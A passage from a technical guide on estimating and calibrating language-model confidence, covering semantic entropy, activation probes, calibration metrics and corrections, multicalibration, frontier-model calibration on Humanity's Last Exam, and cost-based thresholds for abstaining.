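A model can also estimate whether it will succeed before it writes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues called this P(IK), for "I know", and trained a model to predict it from the question. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, studied a version in which the model either attempts a question or passes it to a stronger system. They gave each model five tries at every question, and counted a maths question as solvable if any try was right and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were.

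Six open models made poor decisions when they were only prompted. Their macro-F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.74 on maths and from 0.42 to 0.55 on science. Reinforcement learning that rewarded decisions matching the labels raised these ranges to 0.75–0.89 and 0.57–0.69, and the models kept their problem-solving ability. Training them simply to output the correct label reduced their performance, on average, to a third of its original level on maths and a fifth on science.

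This kind of score can save the computation needed for a full answer, but it applies to the question rather than to any particular answer. A model that solves a problem in one try out of five would count as able to solve it, even though four of its answers were wrong. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well commercial models would do.

### Agreement between samples

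A model with no stable answer to a question tends to give different answers when asked repeatedly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They use the term "confabulations" for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer, usually called self-consistency. It works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free text needs a way to recognise that different sentences mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* does this in three steps:

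1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread.

If a share *pᵢ* of the samples falls into group *i*, the entropy is

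*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Suppose eight of ten samples name KRAS G12C, one names KRAS G12D and one names a different protein. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so

*H* = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 ≈ 0.64 nats.

If all ten samples have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, whether the shared answer is true or false. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that token probabilities can in principle still flag a repeated error, if the model gave the answer's tokens a low probability.

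| How ten samples divide | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| All different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The table shows that entropy and self-consistency can rank questions differently. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than a 7-1-1-1 split, so it counts as more certain, even though each answer has only 50% of the samples and the top answer in the 7-1-1-1 split has 70%. The share of samples behind the most common answer is the more direct measure for a system that will give that answer.

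Entropy is also a property of the question, so every answer to it gets the same score. Farquhar and colleagues separately generate the answer they grade, with less randomness. If that answer matched the single sample that named KRAS G12D, its entropy would still be 0.64. A builder can catch such a case by checking which group of samples the delivered answer belongs to.

A score of 0 is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will still give the same answer in all ten samples about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and in all five about 59% of the time. Scores in different units are also easy to confuse. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measures entropy in bits, so the maximum for five samples is 2.32, which is almost the same number as the maximum of 2.30 nats for ten samples but represents half as many different answers.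 One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 8-1-1 example has an entropy of 0.92 bits.

The grouping step introduces its own errors. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some sampled answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The grouping model separated them, so the entropy was high although the answers agreed. Entropy also rises when a question has several right answers, such as "Name a moon of Jupiter." In both cases, a system using the score would withhold good answers.

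#### How well it separates right from wrong

In the 2024 study, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of datasets and open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning. The answers had no source attached, and the labels recorded whether they were correct. A version of semantic entropy that only counts the samples in each group, as in the example above, performed about as well as one that also used token probabilities, so the method can work with a closed model that doesn't provide them.

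Semantic entropy doesn't consistently keep that lead in later comparisons. When Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on maths, semantic entropy over five answers had a macro-F1 of 0.75, and self-consistency had 0.78. The lowest token probability in a single answer reached 0.76 with a fifth of the sampling. One likely reason is that models in the 2024 study were asked for full sentences, which can vary in wording, while numerical answers leave little variation for the grouping step to remove.

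Which signal works better also depends on the task. Shapiro and colleagues compared HALT with semantic entropy figures from another study, all for open models. Semantic entropy did better on conversational questions, with an AUROC of 0.78 against HALT's 0.65. HALT did better on SQuAD, with 0.90 against 0.55. Neither signal is therefore a safe choice until it has been tested on the questions the system will face.

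Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as sampling one, and grouping them requires additional model calls. Each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group, but each comparison requires a check in both directions. Grouping ten answers therefore takes 18 checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

Scoring long answers takes even more computation. To test biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Resampling the whole biography wouldn't have worked, because one version might discuss a person's family and another their career. On 150 hand-labelled claims, this method had a higher AUROC than P(True)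 or asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was true.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe replaces repeated sampling with training data. The builder runs the model on many questions, labels its answers, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token as a list of numbers **h**. Logistic regression then finds weights **w** and an offset *b* that make

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

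as high as possible for bad answers and as low as possible for good ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the time of answering, the model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only one weighted sum.

Most probes learn from answers labelled correct or incorrect. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, came closer to measuring grounding. They asked open models for long, detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and publications. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation in the answers and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two labels as fabricated, so some obscure but real names look invented.

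A probe trained this way scores every token, but some tokens in a fabricated phrase may be correct. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong. Training therefore requires at least one token in a fabricated phrase to score high, while every token in a supported phrase should score low. In use, a phrase's score is the highest among its tokens, and an interface can highlight the phrase while the model is still writing.

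Obeso and colleagues compared this approach with three other signals on Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the AUROC for each. The probe in the last row also uses LoRA adapters, which are small trainable changes to the model.

| Signal | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
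| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes had an advantage on LongFact and TriviaQA because their training data came from the same kinds of question, but they also led on medical answers and maths, which they hadn't seen in training. The maths result is more surprising because the maths labels record whether a solution is correct, so the probe must have learned something broader than recognising invented names.

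Those results are still too weak for a system that acts on every flag. On LongFact, the adapter probe caught 72% of fabricated names at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. In a set of 1,000 names, 200 of them fabricated, it would catch about 145 fabrications, miss 55, and wrongly flag 80 supported names. The labels also contain errors. A human annotator agreed with them on 42 of 50 names. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged names.

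The method also targets names, dates and similar details, so it can miss false relations between real things, such as when an answer credits a discovery to the wrong scientist. The labelling system sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but not reliably enough to make the method a general detector of false claims.

#### Carrying a probe to new subjects

Other probes have transferred less well. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on correct and incorrect answers, and it performed worse on datasets it hadn't seen. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT probe fell to near chance when it moved from HaluBench to RAGTruth. Training data may explain part of the difference. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 training examples per dataset, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 from varied sources for their main models. However, the studies also differ in models and labels, and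 none isolates the cause.

The length of the training answers also matters. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on short ones, with an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on short answers. Probes trained only on short answers did worse on long ones, trailing probes trained on long answers by about 0.10. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but they aren't enough on their own for a system that writes long reports.

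Unlike HALT's detectors, these probes transferred well between models. A probe trained on one of five open models usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of its normal performance when it scored text from another. The builder runs the finished text through the probe's own model and reads the activations there. This could in principle also score answers from a closed model, although Obeso and colleagues didn't test it. Scoring answers from a stronger commercial model would probably be harder, because the probes did worse on text from larger models. Such text may contain true facts that the probe's smaller model never learned.

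*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) examines how activations change from layer to layer. Each layer adds a set of numbers to a running total, and later additions can reinforce or oppose earlier ones. The researchers summarised these changes and combined them with the probability of the model's chosen option. They tested nine open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

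Eusebi and colleagues measured selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. The probe reduced it from 23.6% to 14.9% for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU and from 7.3% to 5.3% for Qwen2.5-72B, but increased it slightly for DeepSeek-67B. The gains were largest where the option probabilities ranked answers badly, so a probe adds little to a token score that already ranks them well. Each probe was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, with labels for correctness, so the results don't show whether it would work on new subjects or detect unsupported claims in free text.

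### Choosing a signal

A builder should start with the score that takes the least work to obtain with the available model access and measure its AUROC on the labelled test set. Sampling or a probe is worth the extra work only if it separates grounded answers from fabricated ones better on the same items. For long answers, the comparison should use claim-level scores.

The 2026 studies of commercial frontier models described here measured stated confidence but didn't compare it with the other signals on the same answers. The results for HALT and the probes cover only open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and those for trained self-assessment cover only models of up to 14 billion. These results may not carry over to a commercial model, even if its provider returns the numbers these methods need.

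| Access | Budget | Signal to try | Models with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text output only | One answer | Stated confidence, preferably with probabilities for several candidates | Commercial frontier models, on multiple-choice and document questions |
| Text output only | Five to ten answers per question | Self-consistency for short answers; semantic entropy for sentences | Open models up to 70B; GPT-4 on biographies |
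| Token probabilities | One answer | Average or lowest token probability | Open models up to 70B |
| Token probabilities | One answer and one further prompt | P(True), with the answer shown as the user's | Open models up to 70B |
| Token probabilities | One answer, plus thousands of labelled responses for training | HALT | Open models up to 70B |
| Model weights | One answer, plus labelled answers for training | Probe, at the level of single names for long text | Open models up to 72B |
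| Model weights | A decision before answering, plus further training of the model | Trained self-assessment | Open models up to 14B |
| Text output, plus a separate open model | One extra pass through the open model | Probe on the open model's activations | Tested only on text from other open models, up to 70B |

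## Calibrating the score and measuring what it separates

A raw confidence score is rarely an accurate estimate of the probability that an answer is right. Answers with a token probability or stated confidence of 0.9 may be right only 60% of the time, yet the same score may rank good answers above bad ones quite well. A builder can use the labelled test set to measure both calibration and ranking, and then correct the scores, although correction improves their values much more than their ranking.

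### Three measures on one set of answers

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them fabricated, and its confidence score takes only three values.

| Score | Answers | Grounded | Fabricated | Share grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 30 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the score in the first column of this table and the share of grounded answers in the last, weighted by the number of answers in each row. With continuous scores, the builder first sorts the answers into bins, often ten of equal width. If bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *N* answers, conf(*b*) is their average score and acc(*b*) is the share that are good, then

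ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|.

Here each score has its own bin, so ECE = 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.03. On average, the score differs from the observed rate by three percentage points.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. Write *sᵢ* for the score of answer *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the answer is good and 0 if it is bad. Then

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*sᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

A grounded answer with a score of 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the sum, while a fabricated one adds 0.9025. The three rows of the table add 28.5, 38 and 50, so the Brier score is 116.5/1,000 = 0.1165. The 30 fabrications at 0.95 are 3% of the answers but account for 23% of the total. (Brier's original formula sums over both outcomes and would give twice this value.)

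*AUROC* ignores the values of the scores and uses only their order. There are 800 × 200 = 160,000 ways to pair a grounded answer with a fabricated one. A pair counts 1 if the grounded answer has the higher score and ½ if the scores are equal:

- Each of the 570 grounded answers at 0.95 beats 170 fabrications and ties with 30, which gives 570 × 185 = 105,450.
- Each of the 150 at 0.80 beats 120 and ties with 50, which gives 150 × 145 = 21,750.
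- Each of the 80 at 0.50 only ties with 120, which gives 80 × 60 = 4,800.

The total is 132,000, and 132,000/160,000 = 0.825.

A constant score of 0.80, like the earlier forecaster's, has an ECE of 0 on these answers, better than 0.03. But every pair is a tie, so AUROC falls to 0.5, and the Brier score rises to 0.16. Someone who looked only at ECE would choose the constant score, even though it can't separate grounded answers from fabricated ones.

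The Brier score registers the loss because it combines calibration with separation. For the original scores, it splits into three parts:

0.1165 = 0.16 − 0.046 + 0.0025.

The constant score has a Brier score of 0.16. The system lowers this by 0.046 by sorting answers into groups with different fabrication rates, but raises it by 0.0025 because its scores don't quite match those rates. Perfect calibration would therefore improve the system's Brier score by only 0.0025. Reducing the remaining 0.114 would require scores that separate the answers better.

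### A well-calibrated score that barely ranks

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six ways of scoring answers from four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three sets: TruthfulQA, Natural Questions (real search queries) and ARC-Challenge (school science). A program labelled the 600 answers by matching them to reference answers, so the labels measure correctness rather than support from a source. A higher score means an answer is more likely to be wrong, the opposite of a confidence score.

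| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, five samples (reversed) | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Entailment check against the supplied context | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| The model's own ratings of its claims | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| A second model as judge (reversed) | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| Entailment check against retrieved pages (reversed) | 0.510 | 0.454 |

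Semantic entropy had by far the lowest calibration error, but it rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one only 53% of the time. The model's own ratings ranked answers best, but they were off by 39 points on average.

The low ECE is less impressive than it looks, because about 56% of the 600 answers were wrong and a program that gave every answer 0.56 would have had an ECE near 0. Cherif also reversed the semantic entropy score, replacing *s* with 1 − *s*, because on these models it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The figure of 0.083 is therefore for a score whose direction Cherif chose after seeing the labels. Reversal can change calibration, although the paper states that it doesn't. If 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are wrong, the score is calibrated for those answers, but after reversal they score 0.1 and the gap is 80 percentage points. Reversal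 also made the retrieval check slightly worse at ranking the 600 answers. It ended at 0.454, whereas its original scores would have scored 0.546.

Much of the difficulty comes from pooling three very different question sets. The models were wrong on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions, 74% of the search queries and 2.5% of the science questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.70 on the science questions but 0.45 on TruthfulQA, and the 0.70 rests on only five wrong answers, all from one model. We can't conclude much about larger models from these results, but builders can easily repeat the useful practice of reporting ECE and AUROC together and checking on labelled answers that the score points in the right direction.

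Self-consistency has the opposite problem, which is easier to address. Cherif divided the 600 answers into eight equal groups by score. The most confident group had an average confidence of 0.93, but 36% of its answers were wrong. The least confident group had an average confidence of 0.57, and 73% of its answers were wrong. The scores put the answers in roughly the right order but are much too high, an error that calibration methods can reduce.

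### Correcting the values

*Post-hoc calibration* corrects each score without changing the model. The builder fits the correction on labelled answers held back for this purpose, called a calibration set. The four common methods differ mainly in how flexibly they can adjust the scores.

*Temperature scaling* fits a single number, *T*. It converts a score to log-odds, *z* = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), divides by *T*, and converts back:

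*s′* = σ(*z*/*T*),

where σ is the same squeezing function that probes use. The builder chooses the *T* that makes the observed labels most probable. A value above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5, and a value below 1 pushes every score away from it. Guo and colleagues recommended the method for image networks, where the usual fault was overconfidence across the board.

*Platt scaling* fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

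*s′* = σ(*az* + *b*).

The extra number *b* shifts all the log-odds up or down, so the method can lower a score of 0.5, which temperature scaling can never move. (The log-odds of 0.5 are 0, and 0 divided by anything is still 0.)

*Histogram binning* replaces every score in a bin with the share of good answers in that bin, so the correction doesn't need to have a particular shape.

*Isotonic regression* also uses observed shares, but never gives a higher score a lower corrected value. If the shares for neighbouring scores are out of order, it merges the groups and uses their combined share. For example, if 75% of 100 answers scored at 0.80 were good but only 70% of 100 answers scored at 0.85 were, both groups would get 0.725. The data therefore determine the scores at which the corrected value rises.

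Fitted to the 1,000 answers above, the four methods give these results.

| Method | 0.95 becomes | 0.80 becomes | 0.50 becomes | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.1165 | 0.825 |
| Temperature scaling (*T* = 1.04) | 0.944 | 0.790 | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.1163 | 0.825 |
| Platt scaling | 0.949 | 0.759 | 0.395 | 0.004 | 0.1140 | 0.825 |
| Histogram binning | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1140 | 0.825 |
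| Isotonic regression | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1140 | 0.825 |

Temperature scaling makes ECE slightly worse. It cannot change a score of 0.50, where the error is largest, and lowering the 0.80 group also lowers the 0.95 group, which was already well calibrated. Platt scaling, which fits one more parameter, removes nearly all the error.

#### How many labels each method needs

Binning and isotonic regression look best in the table partly because they were tested on the same answers they were fitted to. Histogram binning always has an ECE of 0 on its own calibration set, even if the scores are random. Testing them fairly requires a second set of labelled answers.

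The flexible methods also need more labels, because they estimate the share of good answers separately for each bin. If 75% of the answers in a bin are good, 100 labels give a margin of error of about ±8.5 percentage points, and reducing it to ±3 points takes about 800. Ten evenly filled bins would need about 8,000 labels, and real scores are rarely spread evenly. In Sánchez's document test, GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers between 90 and 100, so nine of ten equal-width bins would have been almost empty.

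Temperature scaling and Platt scaling use every label to estimate one or two numbers. If 80% of 400 labeled answers are good, the overall share of good answers is known to within about four percentage points, which is enough to correct general overconfidence. With a few hundred labels, Platt scaling is usually a good place to start. Binning or isotonic regression becomes worthwhile with several thousand labels, if a plot of score against the observed share of good answers has a shape that Platt's curve can't fit.

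Small bins also distort ECE. If a score is perfectly calibrated at 0.80 and a bin holds 20 answers, the observed share will differ from 0.80 by seven points on average by chance, and ECE includes this gap as error. A small test set with many bins therefore makes a well-calibrated score look miscalibrated, and published ECE values are hard to compare unless the bins and the number of answers are similar.

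#### Why the ranking stays the same

The AUROC column doesn't change because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which temperature scaling preserves for any positive *T* and Platt scaling preserves for any positive *a*. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't put a lower score above a higher one. A score with an AUROC of 0.527, like semantic entropy in Cherif's test, will still have about 0.527 after any of these corrections.

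Some corrections can change the order of the scores. A negative *a* reverses a score that ranks answers backwards, and histogram binning swaps two bins if the higher one has a larger share of bad answers. But any method that uses only the score must give equal scores the same corrected value, so it can't separate the 30 fabrications at 0.95 from the 570 grounded answers at that score without more information about the answers.

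### Groups hidden inside an average

That further fact can be as simple as the subject of the question. Suppose 50 of the 600 answers scored 0.95 concern a rare subject, such as obscure bacteria, and 25 of those are fabricated, while only 5 of the other 550 (under 1%) are. Together the 600 answers are wrong exactly 5% of the time, so they add nothing to ECE. But someone who asks only about obscure bacteria would see "95%" beside answers that are wrong half the time.

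If the system can recognise the subject, it can give the 50 answers a score of 0.50 and raise the other 550 to 0.991. With histogram binning for the remaining 400 answers, the Brier score falls from 0.114 to 0.103 and AUROC rises from 0.825 to 0.883. The ranking improves because the correction now uses the subject as well as the score.

*Multicalibration* extends this to many groups. It requires the score to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap, so a question about drug regulation can count as both medicine and law. A common algorithm checks each combination of a group and a score value and computes

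(share of all answers in the combination) × (score − observed share of good answers)².

The algorithm corrects the combination with the largest value and repeats until the error in every group is below a chosen tolerance. In the example, the rare subject at 0.95 has a value of 0.05 × 0.45² = 0.0101, while all the answers at 0.50 together have a value of 0.20 × 0.10² = 0.0020. The algorithm therefore corrects the rare subject first, which lowers the Brier score by the same 0.0101.

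#### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models in 2024, with groups based on the topic of the question. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, October 2026) added groups based on how the model reasoned. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, answered ten yes-or-no questions about this text, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, treats at least two answers as plausible, retracts an earlier claim, or checks a key step. Each question defined one group. Gemma's input did not include the original question, the reference answer or the confidence score.

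Calibrating by topic can hide errors, as one set of answers from the experiment shows. After this calibration, 87 answers about computer security had scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average score was 0.761 and 74.7% were right, so the scores looked calibrated. But only 17 of the 34 answers whose reasoning included several serious candidates were right, compared with 48 of the other 53. The scores were too high for the first group and too low for the second, and these errors cancelled in the average.

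Qwen3-8B answered questions from four sets without any documents to consult. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, while TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short answers. Each answer was labeled by whether it matched the reference. The model's uncorrected score was a version of P(True). The table gives Brier scores on answers not used in the fitting. The "constant" row, calculated from the accuracies, is the Brier score from assigning every answer the average accuracy of its set.

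| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 83% | 75% | 62% | 21% |
| Constant | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Uncorrected score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

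On MMLU, ordinary binning cuts the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.137, only slightly below the constant's 0.139. Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting the values, and the binned score hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. With both topic and reasoning groups, the Brier score is 20% to 34% below the constant's on the four sets. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups accounts for a reduction of 4.5% to 15%.

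The gains for the worst-calibrated topic are less even. On PopQA, binning without groups left one topic with a squared calibration error of 0.436, a typical gap of 66 percentage points between score and accuracy. Topic groups reduced the error to 0.090, and topic and reasoning groups together reduced it to 0.096, but both results still leave a gap of about 30 points. Some of the remaining error is probably due to chance, since the test divides each topic into ten bins. Still, a builder who chooses multicalibration to protect a particular subject should check the error for that subject rather than rely on the average.

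Adding groups does not always help, either. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example with three equally common kinds of answer that are right 100%, 0% and 60% of the time, with starting scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two kinds, the algorithm corrects both perfectly. If a second group contains all three kinds, the algorithm makes the largest single correction first, ends up with a score of 0.8 for every kind, and stops because the remaining error is within the tolerance. Each new group therefore needs a test on held-out answers.

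Some of the benefit may also come from using a larger model to read the reasoning. Gemma has 31 billion parameters and Qwen3-8B has 8 billion, so Gemma may have detected mistakes that Qwen did not. When the smaller Qwen3-4B read the reasoning, the combined Brier score on MMLU was 0.124, much closer to the 0.127 from topics alone. But groups based only on the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think", when combined with topics, scored 0.118 on MMLU and achieved about 60% of the full gain on three of the four sets. A builder could try that version first, since it only requires counting words.

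#### Using a correction on other questions

A correction fitted on easy questions can be worse than no correction on hard ones. The researchers fitted each method on one question set and tested it on another. When they fitted on MMLU, where 83% of answers were right, and tested on PopQA, where 21% were, histogram binning without groups had a result of 0.464, against 0.382 for the uncorrected score (lower is better). The correction did worse because it was fitted to data where most answers were right.

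Using reasoning groups alone reduced the damage. They scored 0.245 in the same test and did better than topic and reasoning groups together in 11 of the 12 transfers between sets. This may be because a trace full of doubt suggests a wrong answer on any subject, while a list of topics drawn up for MMLU fits PopQA badly. But 0.245 is still much worse than the 0.166 from predicting PopQA's overall accuracy for every answer, so even a modest sample of labelled answers from the new questions would be worth having.

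### Calibration errors of frontier models

The most regularly published calibration figures for large commercial models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and states its confidence. Another model then compares the answer with the reference, so the labels measure correctness.

The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error rather than ECE. RMS error is the square root of the average squared gap across bins, so large gaps count for more. On the 1,000 answers above, the RMS error is √(0.2 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10²) = 0.05, compared with an ECE of 0.03. With the same bins, RMS error is never smaller than ECE, so a comparison shouldn't mix the two.

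In November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39%. The second most accurate model answered 46.5% correctly and had a calibration error of 20%, the lowest of any model listed. The table lists earlier entries by name. The May entries are in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* and the February entries are in an older copy of it, both of which reproduce Scale's figures.

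| Model | Figures as of | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 May 2026 | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 1 May 2026 | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 May 2026 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 February 2026 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18 February 2026 | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18 February 2026 | 24.4% | 67% |

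Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration here. The runner-up and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are almost equally accurate, but their RMS calibration errors are 20% and 51%, respectively. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't exceed this error, so the runner-up's average stated confidence was at most about 67%, while Gemini's could have been as high as 97%.

Calibration has improved more slowly than accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam*. When the test came out in early 2025, accuracies were below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. That April, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that those two models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. By August, the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the test answered 25.3% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50%. The lowest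 error of any listed model was 34%. Over the next 15 months, the top accuracy more than doubled, while the calibration error of the most accurate model fell by about a fifth. Only one model listed in November 2026 had an error below 34%.

These percentages probably overstate the errors that users meet on ordinary questions. The organisers kept only questions that several leading models had got wrong, which favours questions that models answer wrongly but confidently. The answer key also contains mistakes. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the test's team partly replicated the finding. When the key is wrong, a confident, correct answer lowers a model's measured calibration as well as its accuracy.

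The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, so readers can't tell how much of a 50% calibration error a builder could remove. Two models could each answer 46% of the questions correctly, with one stating 99% confidence when it is right and 97% when it is wrong, and the other always stating 98%. With ten equal-width bins, both would have a calibration error of 52%. A builder could use a few hundred labelled answers to turn the first model's confidence into an almost perfect detector of wrong answers. For the second model, the best possible correction is to replace every 98% with 46%.

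## Choosing when to answer and bounding the error

A calibrated score estimates the chance that an answer is good, but whether to give the answer also depends on how much harm a bad one would do. The builder must choose the threshold *t* that a score must reach before the system answers, and then estimate how many bad answers the system will still give.

### A threshold based on costs

Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition supplies the reasoning. Suppose a good answer costs nothing, an error costs *e* and an abstention costs *a*. If an answer has probability *p* of being good, giving it costs (1 − *p*) × *e* on average, and withholding it costs *a*. Answering is at least as cheap when

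*p* ≥ 1 − *a*/*e*.

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.9 if an error does ten times as much harm as an abstention, and 0.5 if it does twice as much.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, express the same trade-off in points. A good answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a bad answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the penalty is 4 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being good earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining.

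This argument applies to probabilities, so an uncalibrated score can lead to the wrong decision. Among the 1,000 answers in the calibration example, 200 had a score of 0.80 but only 150 of those were grounded. With a penalty of 4, giving all 200 answers would earn 150 points for the grounded ones and lose 200 points for the other 50. Calibration lowers their score to 0.75, and the system then withholds them.

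### The risk-coverage curve

Each of those 1,000 answers has one of three scores, so the builder can choose one of three thresholds or never answer. The last three columns show the total points under different penalties.

| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Fabricated answers given | Selective risk | Points, penalty 1 | Points, penalty 4 | Points, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 30 | 5% | 540 | 450 | −30 |
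| 0.80 | 80% | 80 | 10% | 640 | 400 | −880 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 200 | 20% | 600 | 0 | −3,200 |

With a penalty of 1, the system should answer 80% of the questions, and with a penalty of 4, it should answer 60%. With a penalty of 20, it should answer none, because even its most confident answers are wrong too often.

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls. The area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Eusebi and colleagues used AURC to test their probe. For the 1,000 answers, the area is 0.076 with ties in score broken at random. A random ranking would give 0.20. A perfect ranking would give 0.021 rather than 0, because coverage above 80% has to include some of the 200 fabrications.

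The area under the risk-coverage curve depends on the share of bad answers as well as on how well the confidence score ranks answers, so it isn't comparable between easy and hard question sets. It also includes levels of coverage that a builder may never use. A builder who plans to answer 60% of questions needs the risk at 60% coverage, since two scores with the same area can differ there.

### Scoring decisions over many risk levels

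A builder who knows the costs can compare systems at one threshold. Someone comparing models for many uses can't, so Wu and colleagues average over all thresholds. Their *Behavioral Alignment Score* (BAS), published in April 2026, treats every *t* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A system with confidence *s* answers whenever *t* is at most *s*. Adding up its points over that range gives

*s* for a right answer, and *s* + ln(1 − *s*) for a wrong one.

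If an answer given with confidence *s* has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). This is highest when *s* = *p*, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. A wrong answer given with confidence 0.95 loses about 2 points, and one given with 0.9999, the highest confidence Wu and colleagues allow, loses about 8.

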